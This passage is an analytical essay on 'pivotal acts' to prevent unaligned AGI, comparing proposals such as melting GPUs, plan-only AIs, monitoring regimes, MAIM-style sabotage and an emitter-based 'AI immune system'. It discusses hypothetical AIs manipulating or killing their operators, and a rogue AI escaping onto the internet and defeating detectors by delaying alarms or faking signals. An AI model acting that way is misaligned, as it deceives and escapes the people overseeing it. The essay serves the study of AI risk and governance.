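The best case for a narrow AI is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. People had failed to solve that problem for decades, and nobody worries that AlphaFold 2 will take over the world. Yudkowsky said that if designing nanomachines were the same kind of problem, a successor to AlphaFold could perhaps do it just as safely. He doubts this, but he called something close to it one of the more plausible miracles people could name in advance. He also admitted he couldn't have predicted that a system with so little general intelligence would solve protein folding by 2021.

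A commenter on the conversation asked why nanomachines that melt GPUs should be harder to make safe than self-driving cars. The commenter suggested training them to recognize GPUs, giving them simple rules for moving around, restricting the materials they use to copy themselves, and perhaps steering them by remote control. Someone replied that the AI designing the machines is what needs aligning. The first commenter then proposed teaching that AI little besides physics and chemistry, so that it would know too little about people to outwit them, and testing its designs in simulations and isolated laboratories.

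This would help, though when Yudkowsky raised a similar question in a conversation with Ngo, he answered "perhaps, but not by default". Tests in an isolated laboratory can show that a machine melts a GPU and ignores a microwave oven, but not how trillions of machines would behave in every environment on Earth, especially once people started trying to deceive them.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to work out how much science a narrow AI could do. Ngo argued that, before anyone built AGI, specialized AIs would be better at research than people of well below average intelligence. He thought it would be strange if the AIs' abilities then stopped somewhere in the small gap between those people and Einstein, since human brains are so similar. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit lay below that range, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

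Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test that would settle their dispute. Ngo asked about a language model that could debate competently with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that if it was repeating arguments from the internet, it might still be unable to do science or design nanotechnology. AI systems have improved enormously since GPT-3, but better theorem-proving wouldn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky had already allowed for it. A better test would be whether an AI can make original discoveries in engineering while remaining bad at long-term planning in the world.

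Another LessWrong commenter said the answer depends on how capable AIs must be before they can pursue goals in the real world. If that level is far above what a pivotal act needs, there is mostly no reason to worry about the ability. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversations, doesn't expect that level to be so high. He thinks systems built from shallow patterns will neither save nor destroy the world, and that both become possible only when AIs can make much deeper plans.

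### An AI that only writes plans

People can also try to separate thinking from acting. Ngo asked about a system that writes plans for humans to look at but doesn't carry them out.

Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence designing nanomachines is about equally dangerous whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or people read them and retype them into an email. Ngo then described a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be somewhat safer, but said that people could describe the actual world to it and call that hypothetical. He thought the planner would be one line of code away from the AI that everyone fears.

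Ngo hoped that training could make an AI spend 99% of its effort on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

Soares explained why they locate the danger in the plan. A plan for founding a startup that would make you rich in nearly any circumstances would need ways to recover from every setback, perhaps including ways to exploit each competitor's psychological weak points. Such a plan would be alarming no matter who or what wrote it. A plan to save the world has to overcome even more obstacles, yet its users also want it to give way to one of them, people deciding to stop or change it. Soares considers this combination very unnatural.

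A safe plan is easy to produce if it doesn't have to work. Yudkowsky joked that he could write a program that prints instructions for Ngo to save the world. The danger comes from the hard thinking needed to produce a plan that succeeds where people's own plans have failed.

A LessWrong commenter sketched how a future language model might do that thinking without being an agent. The model would generate thousands of rough plans for melting GPUs, rate them for feasibility, break the best ones into steps, and rate those steps. The commenter saw no stage at which the model would need goals of its own.

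One reader replied that if the best plans are good enough to outperform people, they may also be good enough to be dangerous. The commenter thought it mattered more whether the process was trying to deceive its users. If it wasn't, they could add safeguards, starting with asking whether a plan was safe. Another reader objected that a language model would be a poor judge of untried engineering, and that the necessary discoveries require goal-directed investigation.

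The commenter has a point that the replies don't fully answer. People can often check a solution they could never have found, such as a long proof, so they can sometimes review a plan they couldn't have invented. But no machine can verify a plan for changing the world the way it verifies a proof, and choosing among thousands of plans makes mistakes more likely, because the top-rated plan may have a flaw that the raters couldn't see.

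Even a perfectly safe planner would not stop other groups from using the same technology differently. A participant in a similar discussion warned that as long as researchers publish their work, people will turn passive systems into active and dangerous ones. Someone else disagreed, noting that experiments that make viruses more dangerous are rare because scientists know the risks. Fewer dangerous experiments would help, but would not meet Barten's standard of "no-one, ever".

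### If a weak act exists, why hasn't anyone done it?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that if an AI only slightly smarter than a person could perform a pivotal act, he would instead gather the smartest people alive and have them do it. The only large enough act he could imagine such an AI performing was building an aligned superintelligence, and an AI would already have to be aligned to be trusted with that job.

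His reasoning conflates being too hard for people with needing a dangerous AI. AlphaFold 2 shows that a task can be beyond people and still not need a dangerous AI. This doesn't prove that such a pivotal task exists, but human failure alone can't rule one out.

Some acts may be within human ability but remain undone for other reasons. One commenter asked whether the American government could bomb every advanced chip factory today, without AI. A participant who had become fairly optimistic about acts without AI answered "sort of", but asked whether any government would really do it and whether it would help or merely drive AI development underground. This example would refute Yudkowsky's premise if the bombing were pivotal, which he denies.

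Cost could be another reason. An ordinary AI with no dangerous abilities could compare shipping records, power data and satellite images for thousands of sites much more cheaply than human analysts. That could make a regime affordable for governments that had already agreed to one, though it wouldn't persuade a reluctant government.

The remaining evidence is Yudkowsky's report that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none. That is a good reason to distrust the next proposal, but it is much weaker evidence that no such act exists, particularly for AIs whose abilities nobody foresaw.

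### Two standards of risk

If a pivotal act needs a dangerous AI, someone must decide how much danger to accept. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He believes nearly all of the difficulty lies in making extinction less than nearly certain, and that developers who managed this could probably cut the risk to under 5% with only slightly more effort.

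Prevention has to meet a far stricter standard because the AI performs the act once, whereas prevention has to hold against every group for many years. If Yudkowsky's five other actors each ran an AGI with an even chance of causing such a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it all five times would be only about 3%.

The overall chance of success is the chance of surviving the act multiplied by the chance that the prevention then holds. If an AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe during the act, and the prevention has a 90% chance of lasting a century, the overall chance is 54%. With a harmless AI whose prevention had only a 20% chance of lasting, it would be 20%. This is why Yudkowsky prefers a powerful and risky AI to a safe one that leaves everybody else free to keep building AGI.

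But the comparison also depends on what would happen without the act. A 54% chance is a large improvement for someone who thinks humanity otherwise has a 5% chance of surviving the century, but the same act is reckless for someone who puts that chance at 80%. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expected AGI to arrive later than Yudkowsky does, and from many developers at once. The commenter planned to solve the technical problems and persuade influential people to adopt the solutions, and would consider dramatic acts only if a single laboratory were close to an AGI that could destroy the world.

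The two standards are also easy to confuse. Mayer wants a plan concrete enough that people can see it would produce the desired outcome. He could agree with Yudkowsky about the risk of running the AI and still reject an act because it was too uncertain to prevent later unaligned AGI.

### Six proposals compared

One recommendation is that developers consider only acts that would end the acute risk period, and choose the one for which an AI would be easiest to align. The table rates the best-known proposals on both criteria and on the damage each would do if it went as planned. The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has tried any of these acts.

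| Proposal | Prevention | Alignment work needed | Damage if it goes as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting GPUs | Strong while the machines keep working, weaker against AGI on other chips | Very high | High: much of the world's computing is lost |
| Destroying chip factories | Weak: existing chips remain and people rebuild | None, since people could do it | Very high, with mass deaths if the weapons are nuclear |
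| Uploading researchers | None until the uploads find a solution and someone uses it | High | Low |
| Enhancing human intelligence | None until the enhanced people find a solution | Little or none | Low |
| Solving alignment with AI help | None until everyone adopts the solution or someone enforces it | Very high for Yudkowsky, lower for Ngo | Low |
| World monitoring regime | Good for large projects, poor for small ones | Little or none | Moderate: lost research and intrusive inspections |

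No proposal does well on every criterion. Melting GPUs comes closest to real prevention but needs an extremely well-aligned AI. One commenter gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to minimize the number of GPUs. Most people would object to losing their GPUs, so its surest method might be to wipe out all intelligent life.

Wording the order better still leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved. Another commenter suggested asking the AI for the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with minimal disruption to the world, and telling it to interpret the request as intended. To follow even this short order, the AI must determine which projects are unsafe, what counts as disruption, and what its operators mean.

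Uploading researchers is attractive because human minds come with human values. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed running thousands of fast copies of them. Their speed and numbers might make up for ordinary intelligence, which complicates Yudkowsky's claim that minds barely smarter than humans couldn't do enough.

The standard objection is that somebody may build a dangerous AI first, since a computer that can run a human mind can presumably run an AI at least as capable. One reader answered that a limited AI could design a nanofactory to make extremely fast computers for the uploads, but thought that getting it to do neuroscience well would be harder. Another suggested having the AI build a scanning system that people would test on living tissue and then on increasingly complex animals. People would then use that system, rather than the AI, to scan humans.

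Enhancing human intelligence needs the least alignment work, because people could do it without AGI. One commenter considered alignment too hard for now and wanted humanity to stop AI development and work on enhancement until a later generation was better placed to solve alignment. Another doubted that much work on enhancement was happening and named the brain-implant company Neuralink as the only visible effort. In reply, someone mentioned $20,000 for an open-source tool to predict intelligence and educational attainment from people's genes.

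That is tiny compared with spending on AI, and genetically enhanced babies would take about two decades to become researchers. If the first AGI needed 100,000 chips, then even at the slowest measured rate of decline, building one would take only 16 chips about eight years later. Enhancement would therefore need some other act to hold AI back in the meantime.

The same is true of the other proposals that do little damage, because they help people solve the problem but don't stop anyone from building unaligned AGI. The proposals that do stop people rely on force, intrusive supervision or a very powerful AI. Combining a monitoring regime with human enhancement would not need a dangerous AI, but the monitoring would have to keep working for decades.

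### How much hardware to destroy

An attack on hardware also requires choosing how many computers to destroy, and a commenter described the options as a curve. At one end, nobody destroys any computers and AGI arrives on schedule. At the other end, people destroy every computer and AGI development stops indefinitely. The commenter called this a Butlerian jihad, after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In between, destroying more computers delays AGI longer and does more economic damage.

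Moderate destruction may delay AGI too little to justify the damage. Suppose the computing needed for an AGI falls by a factor of 6 a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, and nobody can replace the lost machines. Destroying 90% of the world's AI computing power leaves each group with a tenth of what it had, and better methods make up for that in about 1.3 years. Destroying 99% causes a delay of about 2.6 years, and destroying 99.9% causes one of about 3.9. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the delays are about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 years.

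Destroying the first 90% of the machines therefore adds no more delay than destroying the next 9%. If the damage were proportional to the number of machines lost, anyone willing to destroy 90% should be willing to destroy nearly all of them. But people would probably save the machines they needed most, such as those in hospitals and power grids, so the last few percent could be the most harmful to lose. Because developing new methods takes computing, the destruction might also slow research and lengthen every delay.

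Destroying every computer is the easiest version to specify and requires little judgment from the AI, but it is also the most destructive. Sparing some computers would limit the harm but make the task harder, because the AI would need a great deal of judgment to spare those in hospitals and find disguised AI chips.

### The act Yudkowsky does not name

Yudkowsky may have a better proposal than any of these, since he uses "melt all GPUs" only as a stand-in for an easier act that he keeps to himself. He told Ngo he hoped that humanity could survive by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanomachines, so one guess is that his act involves nanomachines in a setting easier to control than the open air.

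A reader asked whether he planned to explain the act, privately or deniably, to people who could use the information. Another doubted that anyone would be reassured to hear that he doesn't advocate burning all GPUs, only something similarly extreme. A third said they were reassured, because the substitution made clear that the discussion was theoretical.

He is similarly guarded about how to build AGI. He told Ngo that he has specific ideas, but that arguing from them would harm the world if they revealed a correct theory of AI capabilities, and would be unsound if the theory were wrong. His critics may therefore also lack access to some of his reasons for thinking that powerful AIs can't be narrow.

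Keeping an act secret may be sensible if many people would try to prevent it, but outsiders then can't tell whether it would stop unseen groups, how much damage it would do, or whether a weaker AI could perform it. Yudkowsky says that aligning an AI to perform the secret act would be easier than aligning one to melt GPUs, but this doesn't help much because he considers melting GPUs needlessly hard. An act could be considerably easier and still be far beyond anything developers know how to do safely.

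## Could anyone carry out such an act without being stopped or starting a war?

Suppose somebody has solved alignment and built an AGI that does exactly what its operators tell it. They would still have to carry out the act, and keep preventing unaligned AGI afterwards, without the agreement of governments, competitors or chip owners.

How much political support a pivotal act needs depends on how much the AGI can do. A commenter on Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an all-powerful aligned AI in a basement would need no political ability, and a ruler who had already taken over the world would need no technical ability. The commenter found neither case plausible and expected any realistic strategy to need some of both.

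### Would a government seize the AGI?

When Yudkowsky described his GPU-melting machines on LessWrong, a participant asked whether he expected a major government or coalition to back the team. If not, the participant expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and confiscate the AGI as soon as the act took place, then use it for other goals. The state would then have an obedient AGI, but little reason to keep using it to prevent unaligned AGI if it had never wanted to do so.

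Yudkowsky granted most of this. Even with alignment solved, he didn't see how anyone could get into a position to perform the act in anything like the current world. He expected that no big laboratory's owner or local government would knowingly go along with a pivotal act, though he thought they would happily keep making an AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, as long as it didn't look deliberate. The least implausible routes he could name involved Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

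The questioner doubted that Singapore would be enough. They argued that many major governments would be tempted to take the AGI and its team from a small country, and that the country would also face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying other people's valuable property. Another participant replied that other countries would probably be much less tempted to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects.

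This deterrent works only if other governments believe in the ally's power. Without a convincing demonstration, the threat may not deter anybody, but a demonstration before the act would reveal that the project has an AGI. A commenter who had worked on hardware projects added that anyone who threatens states must do so from somewhere safe from both search warrants and missiles.

Yudkowsky admits that he has no solution to this political problem but still ranks it as easier than alignment. That ranking worried the questioner, who thought people might solve alignment by some miracle and then fail at the politics because nobody had worked on it. The questioner hadn't realized before this exchange that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a significant political side, and suggested that he mention it more often, for instance in the Arbital article.

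In another comment, Yudkowsky wrote that destroying all clusters of more than four GPUs and preventing new ones would save the world for an extended period. He meant this to include the reaction of governments and of everyone who would try to rebuild in secret. Two readers applied this to a country such as Iceland. If it destroyed the world's GPUs and another country then bombed its servers or arrested its researchers, the act would have failed. An act that ends this way therefore doesn't count as pivotal, and planners would still need a way to prevent such a response.

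One of the two readers thought that Iceland could manage it. With enough technology, the team could move itself and its AGI out of reach, perhaps to the Moon, though this reader thought that was probably overkill. The reader also found it plausible that the whole world would give way for ten years or so after an overwhelming display of force, and said that major powers had sometimes been surprisingly passive in the past, but would have felt much better about a plan that didn't depend on this.

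The other reader expected scientists' reaction to ruin the plan even if no army stopped it. Researchers everywhere might come to see alignment as the obsession of megalomaniacs, and some of the team might agree. A handful of people would then have to solve the rest of alignment alone. The first reader answered that once the danger was over, humanity could spend twenty or a hundred years arguing about whether the act had been proper. That would be true if the prevention lasted that long, but people who thought the act was a crime would presumably spend those years trying to undo it.

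A government might also step in before the act, and it may soon have clearer legal power to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a proposed US federal law, which he calls Frontier, includes a new emergency shutdown authority. A single Commerce Department official would enforce the law. Mowshowitz warns that if this official weren't interested, nobody could enforce it, because the law would permanently override the states' own rules.

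### How long could the preparations stay secret?

A team that expects a seizure has to finish before anyone notices. The commenter with hardware experience was surprised that people on LessWrong doubt whether regulation is feasible but rarely ask the same about a pivotal act. The commenter thought time and resources, not intelligence, limit such an act. On every system they had worked on, finding a solution took less than 1% of the engineering effort, and the rest went into making it work. If the same held for an AGI's designs, an AGI that found every solution instantly would save less than 1% of the effort.

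New kinds of machines need new factories, permits and custom parts. The commenter said standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took 52 weeks or more during it. The first version usually fails, so engineers have to find out why, change the design and often reorder parts. Five rounds of orders would take 14 to 17 months at the shorter waiting times and five years at 52 weeks each. In Yudkowsky's best case, the first project would have between three months and two years before many others also had AGI.

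Meanwhile, people would wonder about the enormous factory. The commenter imagined technicians getting drunk and bragging about their work, competitors offering the staff huge salaries, and a government cutting off the electricity. The project would cost billions of dollars, and any investor would have to believe in the AGI and keep quiet about it.

The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the AGI could also speed up testing and fault-finding, or find a design that existing suppliers could make. The commenter had considered an AGI that gets every design right the first time, and replied that human contractors would still make some wiring mistakes.

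The delay would apply to an unaligned AGI as well. The commenter accepted that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but thought it would first have to do the same slow construction. If this is right, a pivotal act would be harder to complete in secret, but people would also have more time to notice and stop the kind of AGI it is supposed to prevent.

### The harm in planning it

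Critch's objection applies years earlier, when a laboratory merely intends to shut down all the others by force. He defines force as methods that violate private property or the norms of public communication, including sabotage and threats, even if nobody gets hurt.

Critch had heard dozens of people make the same argument for such plans. They said that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets the others carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, though he would say that "the world", rather than "the group", lets the others carry on. He rejects the conclusion because the group doesn't have to do everything itself. He thinks that long before it has an AGI, it will probably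 develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them and who could then help with regulation.

A laboratory with such a plan would have to hire people who accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that other institutions won't want to work with them, and that distrust will also spread inside the laboratory as it grows. A new employee who expresses an ordinary opinion may look like someone who will betray the plan. Once the laboratory has a powerful AI, the staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that employees who would break into other companies for the greater good might disagree with the laboratory's leaders about what that good is, and might walk out with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive.

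Competitors would find out, partly because people change jobs, and would then fear for their property. They might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people. Critch expects frightened competitors to take more risks so that they can "get there first". These side effects might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it from happening. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise said that talk of burning GPUs encourages a race, because anyone who doesn't build AGI first can expect somebody else to burn their GPUs.

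Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet, because this would do less damage than explosives. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan it. His objection is therefore weaker against a public authority with a legal mandate, although a government's plan to disable other countries' hardware could frighten those countries just as much.

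Critch's case consists of predictions about how people would behave, with no example of a laboratory that tried this. In 2022 he was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't seem to have such intentions. His point about fear is still easy to believe, because competitors would only have to suspect a plan. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted laboratories to act this way, and more who joked about it so ambiguously that a stranger couldn't tell whether they were serious. One reader complained that his essay would make the problem worse by drawing attention to these "intentions" and making them sound evil.

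### Would it be safer not to plan one?

Yudkowsky answered that having humanity develop and control the emergency equipment sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to do it, or at least to get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily). Yudkowsky thought the ban should be vastly simpler to achieve. Until then, he considered the proposal a fairy tale about a better world than this one.

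This is a fair test of whether governments act on expert warnings, but a less direct test of Critch's proposal, which relies on demonstrations that nobody had yet been able to give. A commenter on his essay thought that a shock such as COVID-19 can change politicians' priorities without making them smarter, and that people who have prepared can then get a lot done. The commenter had also noticed that many software engineers began to worry about safety after hearing about the AI systems of 2022. They still had no plan, and getting software engineers to worry is much easier than getting several governments to act.

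Another commenter thought Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. In the commenter's view, people who favor pivotal acts know that others could do the job but don't expect to persuade them. Telling them it is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. The commenter agreed that advocating aggressive action by a single laboratory is harmful, and thought that urging it on laboratories over which one has little influence might be especially bad, because it does harm without making the act any more likely to succeed.

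Bensinger objected that the word "safer" is ambiguous in Critch's case for spreading the work over many institutions. It can mean that a project is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or that a disaster is less likely overall, whoever causes it. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk that a test would harm somebody, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Bensinger is mildly skeptical that renouncing pivotal acts makes a project less likely to cause a disaster itself, and much more skeptical that it makes a disaster less likely overall.

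He is particularly worried about slowing a careful project while it is building its AGI. He expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones anyway, so an extra delay could make them finish too late or cut corners on safety. He would welcome measures that slow the whole field today without making enemies. He also doesn't want anyone to rush into a half-finished plan, which he thinks is more likely if people can't discuss pivotal acts openly for years beforehand.

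Bensinger's distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer Critch's point about racing. If a laboratory's plan frightens a competitor into building an unaligned AGI, the disaster still happens, even though the laboratory didn't cause it directly. Anyone assessing such a plan has to estimate both its direct effects and its effect on competitors.

The answer depends heavily on how bad things look without the plan. Suppose the racing caused by a plan removes a fifth of whatever chance of survival humanity otherwise has. If that chance is 5%, it falls to 4% whenever the plan fails, and the plan is worth having if it has more than about a 1% chance of success. If the chance is 80%, it falls to 64%, and the plan needs more than a 44% chance. One of Bensinger's critics guessed that deliberately planned pivotal acts have about a 2% to 5% chance of being the solution. If one takes this as the chance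 of success, it would justify the plan for someone as pessimistic as the first case and rule it out for the second. (Bensinger doesn't see the act as a desperate gamble. He compares it to the one key that fits a particular lock.)

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a compromise. He agreed that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but thought that well-meaning people who happen to have an AI capable of one should perhaps go ahead. By then they would know that AGI had arrived, that others were probably close behind, and that existing regulation had failed to stop them. He argued that well-meaning teams would have no reason to race each other under this norm, since each would be content for another to act, though no norm would stop bad people from taking over the world.

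This would reduce the years of hostility that Critch describes, but it requires each team to trust the others' motives and skill. It also leaves the final judgment to whoever has the AI. Alexander thought a team could weigh the risk that its AI is unaligned against the risk of waiting, and asked whether there was any reason to expect systematic bias. Critch had given one reason, the pressure to finally make a difference. Even unbiased teams would be dangerous in large numbers. If ten teams each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that their AI was safe enough, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would do so.

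### What could an early AGI do?

Everyone discussed so far assumes an AGI powerful enough to overwhelm its opponents. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to be much weaker, because he thinks AI will improve fairly gradually. Such an AGI couldn't make nanomachines, so it would have to use more conventional means, such as sabotaging existing projects through their software and then monitoring the world for new ones. Herd warns that such a weak attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict.

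The people in charge might also not dare to try it. A government would be more likely to try than a company, but its attempt would also be more likely to provoke a nuclear response from another government. Herd thinks it is naive to expect governments to pass up world-changing power, so a government-controlled attempt is close to his median scenario.

If nobody acts, Herd expects AGIs that follow human orders to spread to more and more owners and become able to improve themselves. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although everyone does worse if all of them do. This version has many players, and it has only one round because whoever attacks first probably wins. A single owner could start a war by ordering an attack. If each owner had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of war would be about 9% with nine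 owners and about 63% with a hundred. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and Herd takes some comfort that they have avoided a nuclear war so far.

A commenter saw a contradiction here. If the first to attack wins, the attack is itself a pivotal act and can't be so difficult. But if a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker can't stop others from building new AIs and taking its place. Herd agreed that winning by attacking first takes the same abilities as a pivotal act, but answered that a successful act can still be very difficult and bloody. He had come to worry most about who would act, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. They may wait until an act would be even bloodier, and the worst owner may move first.

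The contradiction mostly disappears if the two claims apply to different times. An AGI could be too weak for a safe pivotal act in its first year and strong enough for a decisive attack three years later, when many other AGIs exist. Its careful owners would then have to act early with a weak AGI or late against many opponents. After the discussion, Herd changed his forecast and now thinks the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act early, even if it is risky.

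He hopes the AGI owners will carry out the act together. If only a few AGIs exist and their owners have similar values, the owners could declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI projects, share the benefits widely so that other governments agree to it at least nominally, and enforce it with as little force as possible. He hopes talking to a real superhuman AGI would make the danger obvious enough to bring this about. He offers no strong evidence for that and asks his readers to help judge how likely it is.

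### Would rival states allow it?

Herd considers an early AGI that already exists, but a state trying to build one first may never succeed, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. They predict that other states will sabotage its project. Mowshowitz sets out and criticizes their case in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*.

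Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff in which states can sabotage each other's superintelligence projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because neither would survive the retaliation. A state that expects a rival to gain a superintelligence has reason to fear for its own power, even if it doesn't believe that AI could cause extinction. Training a superintelligence will become so expensive that it can only happen at large, obvious sites, so rivals can see the project and interfere with it through anything from covert sabotage to missile strikes. They conclude that a state couldn't hide a national program to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that such a program would provoke hostile countermeasures.

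Their argument is a particular problem for a pivotal act because the state carrying it out has to stop every other project, while a single successful rival is enough to stop that state's project. If three rivals each had an independent 40% chance of stopping it, the project would survive only about 22% of the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states already live under a rough form of this standoff and should make it more stable. They suggest that states build data centers far from cities, agree on which AI projects are acceptable, use AI to help inspect those projects, and state in advance how they would respond to different provocations. These steps are meant to limit any clash and delay superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

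Mowshowitz finds the proposal "highly not crazy" if its assumptions hold, but he doubts several of them. Deterrence works only if a state is confident that its rival takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop the state from building it, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. States have often gambled that others would hold back. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly expected nobody to go far enough to stop it. A superintelligence is also much harder to recognize than a nuclear bomb, so a government might not notice how close its rival was, or might prefer not to believe it.

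Mowshowitz is also unsure that limited sabotage would achieve much. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a well-funded effort to delay a project by at least some months, but he isn't confident of even that, since the developers would keep backups and would defend themselves far better once they took the threat seriously. Human saboteurs would also become less useful as AIs did more of the work and checked it for errors. Missile strikes on many data centers would probably do more damage, but he thinks they would likely start a full-scale war. Still, he considers the warnings about a monopoly somewhat too pessimistic, because preventive strikes have been rare in history and a successful one doesn't automatically escalate.

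If Mowshowitz is right, sabotage wouldn't reliably stop anyone from building AGI, but it could still ruin a pivotal act. A delay of a few months would use up much of the lead that the first project might have, which one LessWrong commenter put at about six months for OpenAI, and would leave several groups close to AGI at once. Hiding the project would reduce this danger, and Mowshowitz expects the rewards for secrecy to be immense, but a reckless project could hide in the same way.

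### Who would have the right to do it?

Even an act that nobody could stop would give a few people control over everyone's future. Soares often hears the objection that no small part of humanity should have so much control, and people sometimes raise it against any attempt to build aligned AGI. He answered the objection in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Soares would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it, and he expects a committee to do it badly. But he agrees that it would be wrong for a small group to decide what the future should look like. He thinks it would be a tragedy for any modern company or nation to fix its values in place for all time, as it would have been if the ancient Romans had done so.

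His solution is to separate protecting the future from shaping it. The group should end the acute risk period, then hand all the larger questions to some process that lets people's moral views keep developing. It shouldn't rush the second step. He says, for example, that an immediate, binding vote by all of humanity on every aspect of the future would not work. Once nobody can destroy the world with AGI, people can take as long as they need to find a better process.

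He gives several reasons to expect the group to hand over its power. Anyone who aligns an AGI must be unusually competent and sane, and he thinks such people are more likely to see why they shouldn't impose their own values. Most people would also be worse off by their own standards if they made their current morals permanent. And as far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid this.

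These reasons apply to alignment researchers, who may not be the people giving the orders. Herd expects those in charge of AGI projects to like power and to prefer their own values to everyone else's. If a government seized the AGI, its officials wouldn't have had to show any competence at alignment. Cederborg's scenarios also suggest that a well-meaning group might hurry because some of its members expected to lose their influence.

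Soares mostly addresses what happens after the act and says less about the people who would lose property or freedom to it without their consent. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter feared that a plan to take over the world and stop everyone else from building AI would end in permanent totalitarianism. This commenter thought humanity was already doomed if that was the only way to survive, and preferred to bet that Yudkowsky was wrong. Another, normally "a hardline libertarian/anarchist", thought most people would lose little by giving up GPUs and was willing to accept total surveillance in this one area.

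A third commenter argued that rule by an AGI needn't resemble a human dictatorship. People enforce bans with prison and fear because they know no better way, but an AGI might make every attempt to build another AGI fail. It could still leave people free to build less dangerous AIs for medicine or space travel. Such a ban would be gentler than a police state, but people couldn't vote to repeal it unless the AGI's makers had built in a way to do so.

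Handing over the power is also not neutral. A reader who strongly endorsed Soares's post pointed out that future people could use their freedom to torture others. The reader found it very hard to weigh that freedom against the chance to end suffering permanently. A group that had just carried out a pivotal act would have to make the same choice.

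## Can agreements, defences or many smaller steps meet the same requirements?

A group that performs a pivotal act controls everyone's future, at least for a while, and many people would like to end the danger without giving any group that control. Some want to spread the work over many institutions or ban dangerous AI by treaty. Others expect aligned AIs to hold off the unaligned ones. Each of these plans must still be certain to prevent later unaligned AGI and be feasible in practice.

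### An immune system for the internet

Critch objects to one actor carrying out a pivotal act, but he wants the same outcome. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes reaching it through a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of emitters can also shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics.

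Critch would call it a pivotal act if a single institution imposed this system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the emitters and installed them in their own territories. He thinks the process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody has to fear a lone group with drastic plans. He asks readers to assume the immune system would be enough, though he admits it needs many more details, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

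Yudkowsky replied by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would stay friendly to its own citizens. He had talked about burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and he thought Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague. A reader who tried to summarize the exchange wondered whether every practical route to a pivotal outcome includes something outside the Overton window.

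Another commenter said that, as far as they knew, non-nuclear pulse weapons still depend on explosive warheads, so a network of emitters would amount to a network of missiles. If it stood in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it would have to fire into another country. It would also fire on false alarms. If it checked a million sites once a day and was wrong in one check out of a million, it would attack an innocent site about once a day. Reducing that to one attack per century would require no more than about one error in 37 billion checks, and such a cautious detector would probably miss more real rogue AIs.

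The same commenter was more optimistic about security, saying that engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack by making the program unchangeable, accepting very little input and having several computers vote on every result. Someone else replied that a detector of rogue AIs can't be that simple, because it has to take in huge amounts of data and receive updates as AI changes. A rogue AI might delay the alarm, move to shielded computers, or falsely signal that the emitters had fired.

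Yudkowsky's objection seems right about the finished system. Fifty governments can share the construction, but somebody must still decide when the emitters fire, including in countries that took no part. Critch still has a point about how to build it, since a network backed by fifty governments would frighten fewer people than one built secretly by a laboratory. But if countries join gradually, a rogue AI could operate in those that haven't joined yet.

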